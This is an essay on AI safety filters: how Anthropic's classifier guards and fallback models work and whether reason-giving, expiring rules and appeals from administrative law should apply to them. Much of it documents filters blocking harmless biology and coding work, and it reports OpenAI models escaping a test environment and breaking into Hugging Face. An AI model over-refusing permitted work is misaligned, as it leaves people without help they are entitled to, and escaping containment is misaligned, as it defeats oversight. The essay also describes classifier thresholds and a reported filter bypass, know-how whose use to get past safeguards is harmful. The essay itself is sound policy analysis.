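# Should AI safety filters cite their rule, lapse by default, and be appealable?

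## How AI safety filters work and what the three proposals would change

AI safety filters stop an AI system from answering requests that its developer judges dangerous. Companies such as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, aim them largely at hacking and biology, two fields where knowledge is often "dual-use", meaning that it serves both protection and attack. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, as Anthropic notes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Filters rely on little more than the text of a request, so they also stop a good deal of harmless work.

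A person blocked in this way typically gets a short notice, an answer from a weaker model and a button for sending feedback. Under the three proposals, a filter would name the rule behind each block, its rules would expire unless someone renewed them, and blocked users could appeal. Lawyers know all three measures well, because public agencies that refuse licences, benefits and visas have used them for decades. How an AI filter works strongly affects whether these measures would do any good and whether they would also help attackers.

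### From question to answer

Suppose a university researcher works on a live measles vaccine, which contains a weakened form of the virus. She asks Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, why the vaccine works less well in infants who still carry their mothers' antibodies, and how a trial could measure the effect. Nothing in a good answer would help anyone do harm. Her question would pass through the model's actual safety filters.

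Some of these safeguards are built into the model. Anthropic trains Claude to decline dangerous requests, and when Claude does so, this is called a model refusal. This kind of training is never completely reliable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes using several layers of defence because each is imperfect on its own.

The next layer is a classifier guard, a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it flags. Anthropic tells software developers to distinguish a classifier block, in which another system cuts Claude off, from a model refusal, in which Claude itself declines. The term "safety filter" covers both.

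*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the guard that Anthropic built for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic calls Fable 5's guards an extension of its previous work. Staff first write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the guard should stop and what it should let through. They generate example conversations from those rules and train the classifier on the examples. A linear probe, a detector that takes very little compute, scores every conversation using the numbers that the main model computes as it processes the text. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier scores the conversation too. The system then adds the two scores, weighted 0.55 and 0.45, and blocks the answer if the total is above a cut-off. Because the guard keeps checking while the model writes, it can block an answer before the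 first word or partway through.

In a December 2025 trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. The system screened only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The written rules shaped its training examples, but it outputs a score for each request without checking the rules.

If the guard flags the researcher's vaccine question, a less capable fallback model answers it instead of Fable 5. At launch the fallback was Claude Opus 4.8, which, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), lacks the reasoning ability to complete the riskiest requests. Biology questions now go to the newer Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, she sees a notice of the switch and a label on the answer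 naming the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the weaker model. She can switch back by hand, but her original question is still in the conversation and may trigger the guard again. Something other than her question may also have triggered it, because the guard checks everything the model reads, including uploaded files, web search results and stored memory.

Fallback is optional for people who reach Claude through their own software. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a program without it receives only a refusal with a short category label. Anthropic also charges for some blocks that occur before any output, including biology blocks, to make large-scale attacks on the filter more expensive. All these fallbacks are visible. Anthropic initially planned to degrade certain answers silently but dropped that plan, as Understanding AI recounts in *Anthropic’s Fable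 is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

How much the researcher loses depends on the gap between the two models, which is small for some questions. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a September 2026 test that used a real question about clinical metagenomics, the search for pathogens by sequencing all the genetic material in a patient's sample. Claude Opus 5.5, which has biology guards similar to Fable 5's, refused the question on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5, the fallback model for Opus 5.5's biology requests, answered it, and the molecular biologist who had written the question gave the answer 75%. The best answers from freely downloadable models got 85%. The test used only one question and one judge, and the loss could be far larger for harder work. Anthropic reports that its protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold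 with Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some filters lifted.

The last layer acts on accounts after the conversation is over. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar capability for 30 days, partly so that staff can find attacks spread over many requests. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, staff detect suspicious activity, investigate it, try to identify who is behind it, then ban the accounts and use the findings to strengthen the filters. Fox Business, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, reported such bans after users had pursued dual-use biological research. Most bans are unrelated to biological research. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million accounts banned between January and June 2026 for all types of violation, including use from unsupported countries.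 One odd question about measles is unlikely to lead to a ban, since Anthropic lists "repeated violations" of its usage policy among the grounds.

### Two kinds of error

A filter makes a false positive when it blocks a harmless request and a false negative when it lets a dangerous one through. The guard scores each conversation and compares the score with a threshold, so one setting controls both kinds of error. If Anthropic lowers the threshold, the guard blocks everything it blocked before and some more, so false negatives cannot rise and false positives cannot fall.

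Suppose, using invented numbers, that a filter receives a million biology requests in a week and 100 of them are dangerous. With a high threshold, it blocks 80 dangerous requests and 1,000 harmless ones. With a low threshold, it blocks 98 dangerous requests and 60,000 harmless ones. Blocking 59,000 more harmless requests to catch 18 more dangerous ones may well be justified if one of those 18 could have contributed to an epidemic. But more than nine in ten blocked requests are harmless under the high threshold, and more than 99 in 100 are under the low one. Wherever dangerous requests are rare, the typical blocked user will have done nothing wrong, even if the filter is a good one.

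The trade-off holds only for a given classifier, and a better one can improve on both counts. Cunningham and colleagues' final system refused 0.050% of queries, down from 0.073% for its predecessor, and the rate at which hired attackers found serious weaknesses fell from about 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand attempts. But better classifiers take time to build, and a company still has to choose a threshold on the day it releases a model.

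Companies also do not always count false positives the way a user would. When Anthropic described the filters on Fable 5.1, a successor model, in September 2026, it defined false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Under that definition, blocking a harmless request is not an error if the company meant to block it. The blocked vaccine question could be a false positive in this sense or an intended block. The guard may have misclassified a question about infant immunity as one about growing viruses, or the rule may cover any professional question about a live virus, in which case the guard applied it correctly. The researcher loses the answer either way, but somebody should correct the decision if the guard made a mistake and reconsider the rule if it did not.

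### The safety margin

Companies deliberately block some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic pictures requests along a line from clearly harmless to clearly dangerous, with an ambiguous zone in between. That zone includes requests to find security holes in software, which both defenders and attackers might make. Anthropic sets the boundary for blocking on the harmless side of this zone, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The probably harmless requests that are blocked as a result make up the safety margin.

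Anthropic made this margin "much larger than in any prior launch" for Fable 5 because Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. Anthropic rates Mythos 5's hacking ability above that of all but the most skilled human experts, and the company's tests suggested that the model could also give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. The margin at launch was so wide that it blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic says it did this knowingly, because the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months. In launch week, a reporter for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to the weaker model, though the same question soon went through normally.

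Anthropic put the share of sessions that triggered the filters, across all subjects, at under 5%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured, because a session may hold dozens of queries and Fable 5's filters cover far more than weapons. An average over all users is also a poor guide to the experience of biologists, who triggered the filter with most of their queries.

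The margin also serves as a buffer. Some attackers will find wording that gets past a filter, but if the boundary is set well short of the dangerous material, a small breach reaches only harmless material. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Anthropic's Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its filter should have kept it from discussing. On 12 June 2026, after learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it shut off access for everybody until 1 July. Anthropic argues that the breach reached only material within the margin, and its evidence is fairly strong because several weaker models, some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests in routine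 coding and debugging.

The episode also suggests why AI companies have an incentive to be cautious. A single reported false negative, mild by Anthropic's account, was followed by almost three weeks without the company's newest public model. A false positive irritates a customer, but most of the loss falls on the customer rather than the company. Competition pushes the other way, since a biologist who meets too many refusals can try another model, but the incentive to be cautious is still strong, and not only for Anthropic. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a conservative approach to dual-use requests and admits that the standard filters "can create high friction for some researchers".

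### The three proposals

Each proposal fits in a sentence, if a "block" includes a request that goes to a fallback model:

1. Reason-giving: whenever a safety filter blocks a request, the company tells the user which rule the request triggered.
2. Sunset clause: every rule that a safety filter enforces ends on a set date unless the company acts to renew it.
3. Appeal: every user whose request a safety filter blocks can ask someone with the power to reverse the block to reconsider it, and receives an answer.

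With reason-giving, the notice telling the vaccine researcher that the model had switched would also name the rule responsible, perhaps one on growing human viruses. She could then see that she hadn't asked about that, or remember that she had uploaded her laboratory's protocol for producing the vaccine strain.

A sunset clause would send her no message. But the June rule against almost all biology would have carried an end date, and from that date her question would have gone through to Fable 5 unless Anthropic had decided afresh to keep the rule. (Anthropic did narrow the rule in August 2026 with no such deadline, though many virology questions still fall back.)

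An appeal would let her explain her work to someone who could release the answer, and that person would have to reply. The current feedback button helps Anthropic improve the filter for later users but doesn't get her a ruling on her own request. She might also get verified access, which is advance permission for a checked person or organisation to use a model with fewer filters. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* points life-science organisations to such a scheme, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists it as a route to the company's most capable model. Her employer would have to apply and pass the checks, and her question would stay blocked in the meantime.

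A company could adopt any of these proposals without the others. For example, it could let its rules expire without ever telling users what they were, or name the rule in every notice but hear no appeals. Appeals help when the filter misapplied a sound rule, while expiry helps when the rule was too broad or is no longer needed. Naming the rule fixes neither problem by itself, but without it a blocked user can hardly tell which problem she has, and her appeal will usually be weak. Naming the rule also gives attackers some information about the filter at every block, whereas an internal rule can expire without revealing anything to outsiders.

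Administrative law governs what powers public agencies have, what procedures they must follow when making decisions, and how a court or tribunal can undo those decisions. In a typical case, such as a refused benefit, a revoked licence or a rejected visa, an official applies a general rule to one of many thousands of files, often without meeting the person concerned. That person did not choose the agency, had no say in its rule and may not know what the rule is. Because a full trial for each decision would be impossible, legislatures and courts have developed protections short of a trial, and there is now a long record of which ones correct mistakes and which ones mostly produce paperwork. That record makes administrative law a more natural comparison for AI filters than criminal law, where a court can spend months on one defendant. A classifier guard also applies rules written in advance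 to an enormous number of cases, and most of the people it stops are harmless. The vaccine researcher did choose to use Claude, whereas nobody chooses a tax office, but she had no more say in the rule that stopped her than a taxpayer has in the tax code.

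## Whether duties written for public agencies suit private AI companies

Nobody doubts that a tax office has to explain why it refused a refund. Anthropic and OpenAI are private companies, though, and most of the law on fair procedure binds only the state. The case for extending it to them is an argument by analogy:

1. Public agencies owe people fair procedure because they hold power over them, because people depend on what they provide, and because people cannot easily go elsewhere.
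2. The leading AI companies now hold similar power, and their users depend on them and cannot easily go elsewhere.
3. So these companies owe their users similar procedure.

"Fair procedure" here means, at a minimum, telling people about a decision and its grounds and giving them a chance to respond.

### Why agencies owe procedure at all

Power, dependence and the lack of an exit explain much of why public agencies owe these duties, but under US constitutional law they are not enough to create them. The Constitution forbids the government to take "life, liberty, or property" without due process of law. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a benefit counts as property only if the person has a legitimate claim to it. David Roth taught at a public university in Wisconsin on a one-year contract. The university did not renew it and gave no reason. It had power over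 him, but he had no legal claim to a second year, so the Constitution did not entitle him to a reason or a hearing.

A blocked user is in much the same position. The vaccine researcher pays for a service that Anthropic openly filters, and her agreement doesn't entitle her to Fable 5's answer to any particular question. Someone who loses the whole model has a better claim. When Anthropic shut off Fable 5 in June 2026, its customer Legion LegalTech sued the US government and claimed a "contractual right and license" to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). A court could accept that claim and still hold that no customer has a right to any particular answer.

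But this objection only establishes what the Constitution requires. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US federal agencies operate, agencies must usually give brief reasons when they deny a written application, even if the applicant had no right to succeed. A legislature could require the same of AI companies, or a company could do it voluntarily. The lack of an entitlement therefore doesn't defeat the analogy, but the analogy would fail if AI companies had no real power over their users.

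### Power, dependence and exit

AI companies have limited power over many people. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Few national agencies write rules for so many. But an AI company can only withhold its own product. It can't fine anyone, revoke a doctor's licence or stop a competitor from answering the same question.

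Some users depend on a model much more than others. Legion, which builds tools for lawyers, told the court that losing Fable 5 did it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). A litigant has reason to exaggerate, but a small software firm plausibly could build its whole working day around one model. Legion was also complaining about losing the model itself, whereas for most people, having one question answered by a weaker model is an inconvenience.

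The best evidence on whether users can switch models when a provider's filters block them comes from an emergency in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Hugging Face's staff needed an AI system to read large volumes of the attackers' commands. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the filters on commercial models blocked the staff's requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified those commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, ran it on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

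Both sides of the argument can cite this case. Hugging Face did switch, and it benefited because none of the sensitive data left its own systems. But it is an AI company with the hardware and specialists to run a large model at short notice, and a hospital under the same attack might have neither.

Switching to a rival company also gets harder when several companies restrict access at once, and it protects users only if the rival's restrictions are different. On 26 June 2026, with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI released its newest model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). For a few days, ordinary customers could get neither company's latest model.

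The second premise is therefore weak for a person who has one question blocked and a usable fallback, but much stronger for a firm that loses its account, or fails to get verified access, while its competitors keep using the same model.

### What US constitutional law requires of a private company

A private company, however powerful, owes nobody constitutional due process unless a court treats its conduct as the state's own. The leading recent case is *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). New York City had chosen a private non-profit to run the public-access channels on Manhattan's cable system. The non-profit aired a film that criticised it, then suspended the film's two producers, who sued under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the non-profit was not a state actor, so the First Amendment did not bind it.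 Constitutional due process claims also require a state actor.

The majority named three situations in which a private body can count as the state: it performs a function that has traditionally belonged to government alone, the government compels it to take a particular action, or the government acts jointly with it. Answering questions has never been a job for government alone, so an AI company that designs its own filter falls outside all three. In a dispute over the rule that caught the vaccine researcher, *Halleck* probably settles the constitutional question in Anthropic's favour, but it leaves open whether other law should impose similar duties.

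### Private bodies that already owe fair procedure

California's courts have long required fair procedure from some private bodies, at first mainly trade unions and professional associations. In 1992 the insurer Metropolitan Life dropped Louis Potvin, an obstetrician, from its lists of preferred doctors, under a contract that let either side leave without cause. When Potvin pressed for a reason, the company pointed to his malpractice history but gave him no hearing. He said that other insurers then dropped him too. In *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Insurance Co.* (2000), the California Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that an insurer owes a doctor fair procedure if its power is so great that removal significantly impairs an ordinary, competent doctor's ability to practise in the area. The court also held that the without-cause clause could not override that right. It did not decide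 whether Metropolitan Life had that much power.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, which makes *Potvin* the most relevant precedent, but its standard would be hard to meet. A virologist who gets a weaker answer can still practise virology. A company that designs proteins might come closer to meeting the standard if it lost access to a model that made its rivals several times faster, but it would have to show that no other provider could fill the gap. A court would also have to extend a rule about careers to customers of a software service, which would be a big step.

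Such a duty can be easy to meet. In *Boermeester v. Carry* (2023), the same court held that private universities owe fair procedure to students they discipline for misconduct. The universities must give students notice of the accusation and a meaningful chance to respond, but they don't have to hold a live hearing with cross-examination.

Britain has imposed duties like these on banks through legislation, which avoids arguing over whether they are analogous to public agencies. Under regulations covering contracts made from 28 April 2026, a bank that closes a customer's payment account must usually give at least 90 days' notice, up from two months, and explain the closure in enough detail for the customer to understand it. The bank must also tell the customer how to complain, including to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free public scheme for settling disputes. Exceptions apply, for instance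 where the bank suspects serious crime or where an explanation would break the law by tipping off a suspect.

These rules are a closer match for AI companies than anything in constitutional law. They bind private firms, are based on how much people need the service, and allow for customers who may be criminals. But they apply when a firm ends its whole relationship with a customer. They do not require a bank to write a letter each time its fraud software holds up a payment, which is the nearest thing in banking to a blocked question. By this comparison, the case for notice and reasons is much stronger for an account ban than for a single block.

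English judges have also reviewed private regulators directly. The Panel on Take-overs and Mergers policed company takeovers in the City of London without statutory power. In *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Datafin* (1986), a bidder challenged the Panel's rejection of its complaint about a rival. The Panel won on the facts, but the Court of Appeal held that judges could review its decisions because it performed a public function and the government had chosen to rely on it instead of legislating. The same court later refused to review a decision by the Jockey Club, which ran British horse racing, to disqualify one of the Aga Khan's horses. The Aga Khan had agreed to the club's rules, and the government had not built its own regulation around the club.

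At present, an AI company looks more like the Jockey Club, because its users accept its terms and it polices its own product rather than an industry. It would look more like the Panel if a government started to rely on companies' filters in place of legislation. The United States has moved some way in that direction. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a joint commitment with the White House on internal controls and independent audits, which keeps the country on a self-regulatory path (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

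### The June 2026 export-control order

The line between public and private is hardest to draw for the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June 2026, after export controls had forced the model offline. The Commerce Department imposed those controls through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, and applied them "until further notice".

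Anthropic had few procedural protections of its own. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, as the statute's text on GovInfo shows. The exemption removes the general duty to give brief reasons and the Act's ordinary route to court. Anthropic therefore faced a block with no explanation, no end date and no obvious appeal, much like the blocks its own users complain about.

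The legal basis was also doubtful. Under the export rules, giving a foreign national controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export, but only if someone "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is "a considerable stretch" to call it a release when a user sends a question and reads the reply, because the user never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make it work. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the authority plausible on its face but called the letter "standardless".

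During the talks that followed, Anthropic trained the new classifier while, in its words, "working closely with the government", and researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. He also reserved the right to bring the controls back (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

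US courts would start from *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) to decide whether Anthropic or the government is responsible when that classifier blocks a programmer's harmless debugging request. In *Blum*, nursing-home patients claimed due process against decisions to move them to other facilities. They lost, even though the state paid most of their bills and regulated the homes closely. The Supreme Court held that a private decision does not become the state's just because the state approves it. The state must have coerced the decision or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was really the state's.

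There is decent evidence that the government coerced Anthropic. According to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI whom Rozenshtein cites, officials first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls when it refused. Anthropic then built a filter against the technique that had caused the alarm, and got its model back. But none of the three reported commitments names this filter or sets its threshold. Anthropic's engineers chose how to build it and how many harmless requests to let it block. Even if government pressure led Anthropic to build the filter, a different fix might have satisfied officials.

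On the evidence so far, the government is responsible for the decision to require some fix, and Anthropic is mostly responsible for the excess blocking. That would change if officials dictated the details in private, which five U.S. senators have asked about. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they asked the administration what legal authority it had for any "stipulated modifications" to a model, particularly where it threatened export controls, and what notice, rebuttal and appeal an affected company would get.

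A blocked programmer would gain little in court either way. Even if judges found coercion, a due process claim would still need an entitlement like the one Roth lacked, though a free-speech claim would not. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court stopped a Rhode Island commission from using veiled threats of prosecution to press book distributors to drop titles it disliked. The publishers won that case against the officials rather than the distributors, and an AI user would probably have to sue the government too.

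Anthropic can loosen a rule it made freely when a user appeals with a good case, but it can't safely do so if it fears that loosening the rule will bring back the export controls. A company should therefore tell users when a government condition lies behind a filter, even if it can't give the details. The biology filter that caught the vaccine researcher is a simpler case, because Anthropic had it in place at launch, three days before the order. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company said that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Under *Blum*, however, approval does not make the state responsible for the filter.

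More filters may come to have this mix of public and private origins. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the voluntary process. Users cannot tell which changes to a model result from such conversations between government and companies.

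### What EU law already requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts procedural duties directly on private companies, so it doesn't need an analogy to public agencies. A company's duties depend on the category of service it provides. The Act covers "intermediary services", which carry or store other people's information. A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request. An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads this information to the public, as Reddit does. The Act defines online search engines separately and doesn't make clear which kind of intermediary service they are.

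| Duty under the Act | Hosting service | Online platform | Online search engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give reasons for restricting a user's content or account | Yes | Yes | Not expressly |
| Run an internal complaints system | No | Yes | Not expressly |
| Assess and reduce risks to society | No | If very large | If very large |

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a first for an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that responds to questions partly by searching the web (PPC Land, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). PPC Land gives the deadline for the extra duties as the end of December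 2026, while the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) gives January 2027.

Designation helps blocked users less than it may seem to. As the table shows, the rights that would help them most, to reasons and to a complaint, apply to hosting services and platforms, but the Commission chose the third category. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is also a hosting service. They concede that its answers fit the definition badly, since the model provides them, not users. But users do provide prompts, which OpenAI stores so that a conversation can continue, and custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up and can share with the public. If OpenAI took down a public custom GPT, that would look much like a platform removing a user's post.

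A refusal to answer is much harder to classify under the Act, which defines content moderation as action against illegal or forbidden information "provided by recipients of the service", that is, by users. When a filter blocks the vaccine question, the question usually stays on her screen, and the filter withholds an answer that the model would have written. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, classify such refusals as "active moderation" for their own research but accept that extending the legal idea to chatbots "is not self-evident".

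The duty to give reasons also applies when a hosting service suspends its service "in whole or in part" because of something a user provided. A filter that withholds a reply because of the prompt arguably does that, which would entitle the user to reasons. This reading seems strained for one blocked question, since the user can immediately ask another, and more strained if the user gets a fallback answer. It fits a temporary lock on a whole subject better. The same provision expressly covers account bans, so if ChatGPT is a hosting service, OpenAI already owes banned users a statement of reasons.

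Other EU laws fill little of the gap. Stanusch and colleagues note that the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, does not address content moderation. Data protection law allows people to contest fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Losing a professional account might meet that test, but having a question blocked would not.

Designation does add scrutiny of the system as a whole. OpenAI will have to assess how its service affects fundamental rights, including the freedom to receive information. It will also have to submit to independent audits and open data to approved researchers, who could try to measure how often the filters stop harmless work. These duties may not cover the chat function, because the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think there is a case for treating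 chat as a "related system" that the risk assessment must cover, but the Commission has yet to settle the point. OpenAI must also assess risks to public security, so an auditor could criticise it for blocking too little as easily as for blocking too much. If the vaccine researcher worked in Lyon and used ChatGPT, the new duties might eventually produce a report on how filters affect biologists, but they would not clearly oblige OpenAI to tell her why it had blocked her question.

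## What it means for a refusal to cite its rule

Even if OpenAI or Anthropic owed the vaccine researcher a reason, she and the company could disagree about what counts as one. The company could tell her that a filter blocked her request, which rule the filter enforces, or what in her message triggered it. Lawyers use "reason-giving" for all three, but each helps her in a different way, and a company might readily supply one and refuse another.

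### Six amounts of explanation

Suppose she asked about infant immunity and attached her laboratory's protocol for producing the vaccine strain, and the attachment triggered the guard. Anthropic could then tell her any of the following, listed from least to most revealing. The wording, rule and scores are invented.

1. Notice that a block happened: "Fable 5 did not answer this message. Opus 5 answered it instead."
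2. A reason code: "Category: bio."
3. The text of the rule: "Fable 5 does not help with growing viruses that infect humans."
4. How the rule applied to this request: "The file you attached describes growing a live virus. Your question about infants did not trigger the rule."
5. How close the request was to the boundary: "Your message scored 0.62. We block at 0.60."
6. What change would have passed: "Fable 5 would have answered the same question without the attachment."

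Notice alone helps the user. If she knows that a weaker model wrote the answer, she can treat it with more care or put the question to another company's model. The reason code adds little, since anyone who asks about a virus can guess that biology triggered the filter. The text of the rule is more useful, but when it doesn't match her question, she will suspect a mistake without knowing what caused it. Once Anthropic tells her that the attachment triggered the filter, she can remove it or argue that a protocol for a weakened vaccine strain shouldn't fall under the rule.

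She would learn from the score that she had only just missed, which might encourage her to appeal but would give her no argument to make. Only the last message lets her get an answer from Fable 5 without further thought.

This order is approximate. The last two could sometimes swap places, because an exact score may well reveal more about a filter than one change that would get the request through. A company can also skip steps, for instance by telling her to remove the file without showing her the rule.

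### What reasons are for

In *Alberto Ignacio Ardila Olivares v. Transportation Security Administration*, Judge Edwards (2016) describes a pilot who received two different explanations from one agency within ten days. Ardila Olivares, a Venezuelan, had applied to a flight school in France to train on large US-registered aircraft, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had to clear him first. On 27 October 2014, the TSA emailed him that it had cancelled his request to train at a school in the United States because of his immigration status. He replied at once that the school was in France, and the TSA reviewed his file again. On 5 November, it sent a second email, which cited the regulation and added only that the agency could not rule out that he posed "a threat to aviation or national security". That email gave him nothing to correct, and he sued.

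The first email was wrong, but it was specific enough for him to spot the error and fix it in one reply. Correction of this kind is one of three purposes that Judge Garland gave for the duty to state reasons in an earlier case, *Tourus Records v. DEA* (2001). The other two are to make the agency consider a request carefully and to give a court something to review if the agency stands by its decision. A fourth purpose is respect, because a person who is given a reason can at least judge whether it is a good one instead of having to accept the refusal on authority.

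The second of these, discipline of the decision-maker, is the hardest to carry over to AI filters. *Best Practices for Adjudication Not Involving an Evidentiary Hearing* (2023), a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, quotes a court on how this works. The court said that having to give reasons makes an agency focus on what its decision is meant to achieve, "releasing the clutch of unconscious preference and irrelevant prejudice". An official who starts writing down her reasons for a refusal may notice that they are thin and change her mind. A classifier guard computes a score, and a message the company attaches afterwards doesn't improve the score. Reasons could still discipline the staff who write the rules and set the thresholds, particularly if thousands of blocked users can see that a rule doesn't fit their requests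 and complain.

Most people would probably feel respected if they got prompt notice of a refusal, an honest statement of the rule and no hint that they were suspects. Correction and appeal require much more, because the user has to know how the rule applied to her before she can dispute it.

### How much explanation the law requires

Section 555(e) of the Administrative Procedure Act requires US agencies to give prompt notice of a denial, with "a brief statement of the grounds for denial". An agency can omit the statement if it is only affirming an earlier denial or if the denial is self-explanatory.

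A brief statement still has to contain a reason. Judge Edwards held that the TSA's second email failed because it "simply parroted" the words of the statute. The TSA had named its rule and repeated the rule's test, but it had not told the pilot why it thought he met the test. In *Tourus Records*, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had taken custody of $50,860 in cash that police had seized from a van. A record company wanted to contest the forfeiture without posting a $5,000 bond and submitted an affidavit to show that it couldn't pay. The DEA replied that the affidavit was "not adequately supported". Garland said this was in substance a statement "not of reasoning, but of conclusion", because the DEA had not explained why it found the support inadequate.

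Both challengers lost anyway. The agencies' internal papers, written at the time, contained proper reasons. The TSA had found a drug conviction and suspected arms trafficking, and the DEA had concluded that the record company was a shell whose president could afford the bond. The courts saw no point in sending the cases back for the agencies to repeat what was already on file.

The standard is also fairly low. ACUS cites *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), in which an official had refused a charter for a new bank in one curt sentence saying that local conditions did not favour it. The Supreme Court accepted the sentence because it made clear that the official thought the bank would be uneconomic. In *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), the Court allowed that a letter might be enough for section 555(e) even though it did not satisfy a stricter labour statute, which required the grounds and the essential facts.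 Section 555(e) requires roughly a sentence or two on how the rule applied, specific enough to show which consideration decided the matter.

Even quick, informal decisions can meet this standard. When a public school suspends a pupil for ten days, it must tell him the charge and, if he denies it, explain what evidence it has, but it can do so orally and without a lawyer present. US agencies that refuse to release records have a similar duty. One office's regulation in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires a notice that identifies the legal exemption, briefly explains how it applies, and gives the name and title of the person responsible for the denial.

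The law sometimes requires an agency to say as much as the last message on the researcher's list. Before a US agency withdraws a licence, it must usually send the holder written notice of the facts against them and give them a chance to comply. ACUS notes that a bland statement that action "is warranted" is not enough. The duty does not apply if the violation was wilful or if public health or safety requires otherwise. For an AI company, the nearest equivalent to withdrawing a licence is banning an account or removing verified access. Telling a customer what to change would make more sense in those cases than when refusing a single question.

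Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights includes the administration's duty to give reasons in the right to good administration. EU courts require enough reasoning for the person affected to understand the measure and for a judge to review it, which again means explaining how the rule applied.

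Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which binds private hosting services, is much more detailed. As Husovec (2024), in *Principles of the Digital Services Act*, sets out, a company that restricts a user's content or account must always tell the user four things:

- what kind of restriction it has imposed
- which facts and circumstances it relied on
- which law or contract term it relied on, and why the content conflicts with it
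- how to seek redress

Where relevant, the company must also state how long the restriction lasts, which countries it covers and whether the company used automated tools. The statement must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances", and the user must be able to use the routes for redress effectively. The company may generate the whole statement automatically. It does not have to give one to senders of deceptive, high-volume commercial content, an exemption aimed mainly at spam.

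Article 17 probably doesn't cover a blocked question to a chatbot, but it works well as a template. Following it, Anthropic would tell the researcher that it had withheld Fable 5's answer, that an automated system had made the decision, which of its terms it was applying, what in her message or file conflicted with that term, and how to complain. Husovec has some sympathy for the idea that procedural rights should be stronger for severe measures and weaker for mild ones. On that view, when a fallback model still answers the question, Anthropic could give a shorter explanation than it would for a ban.

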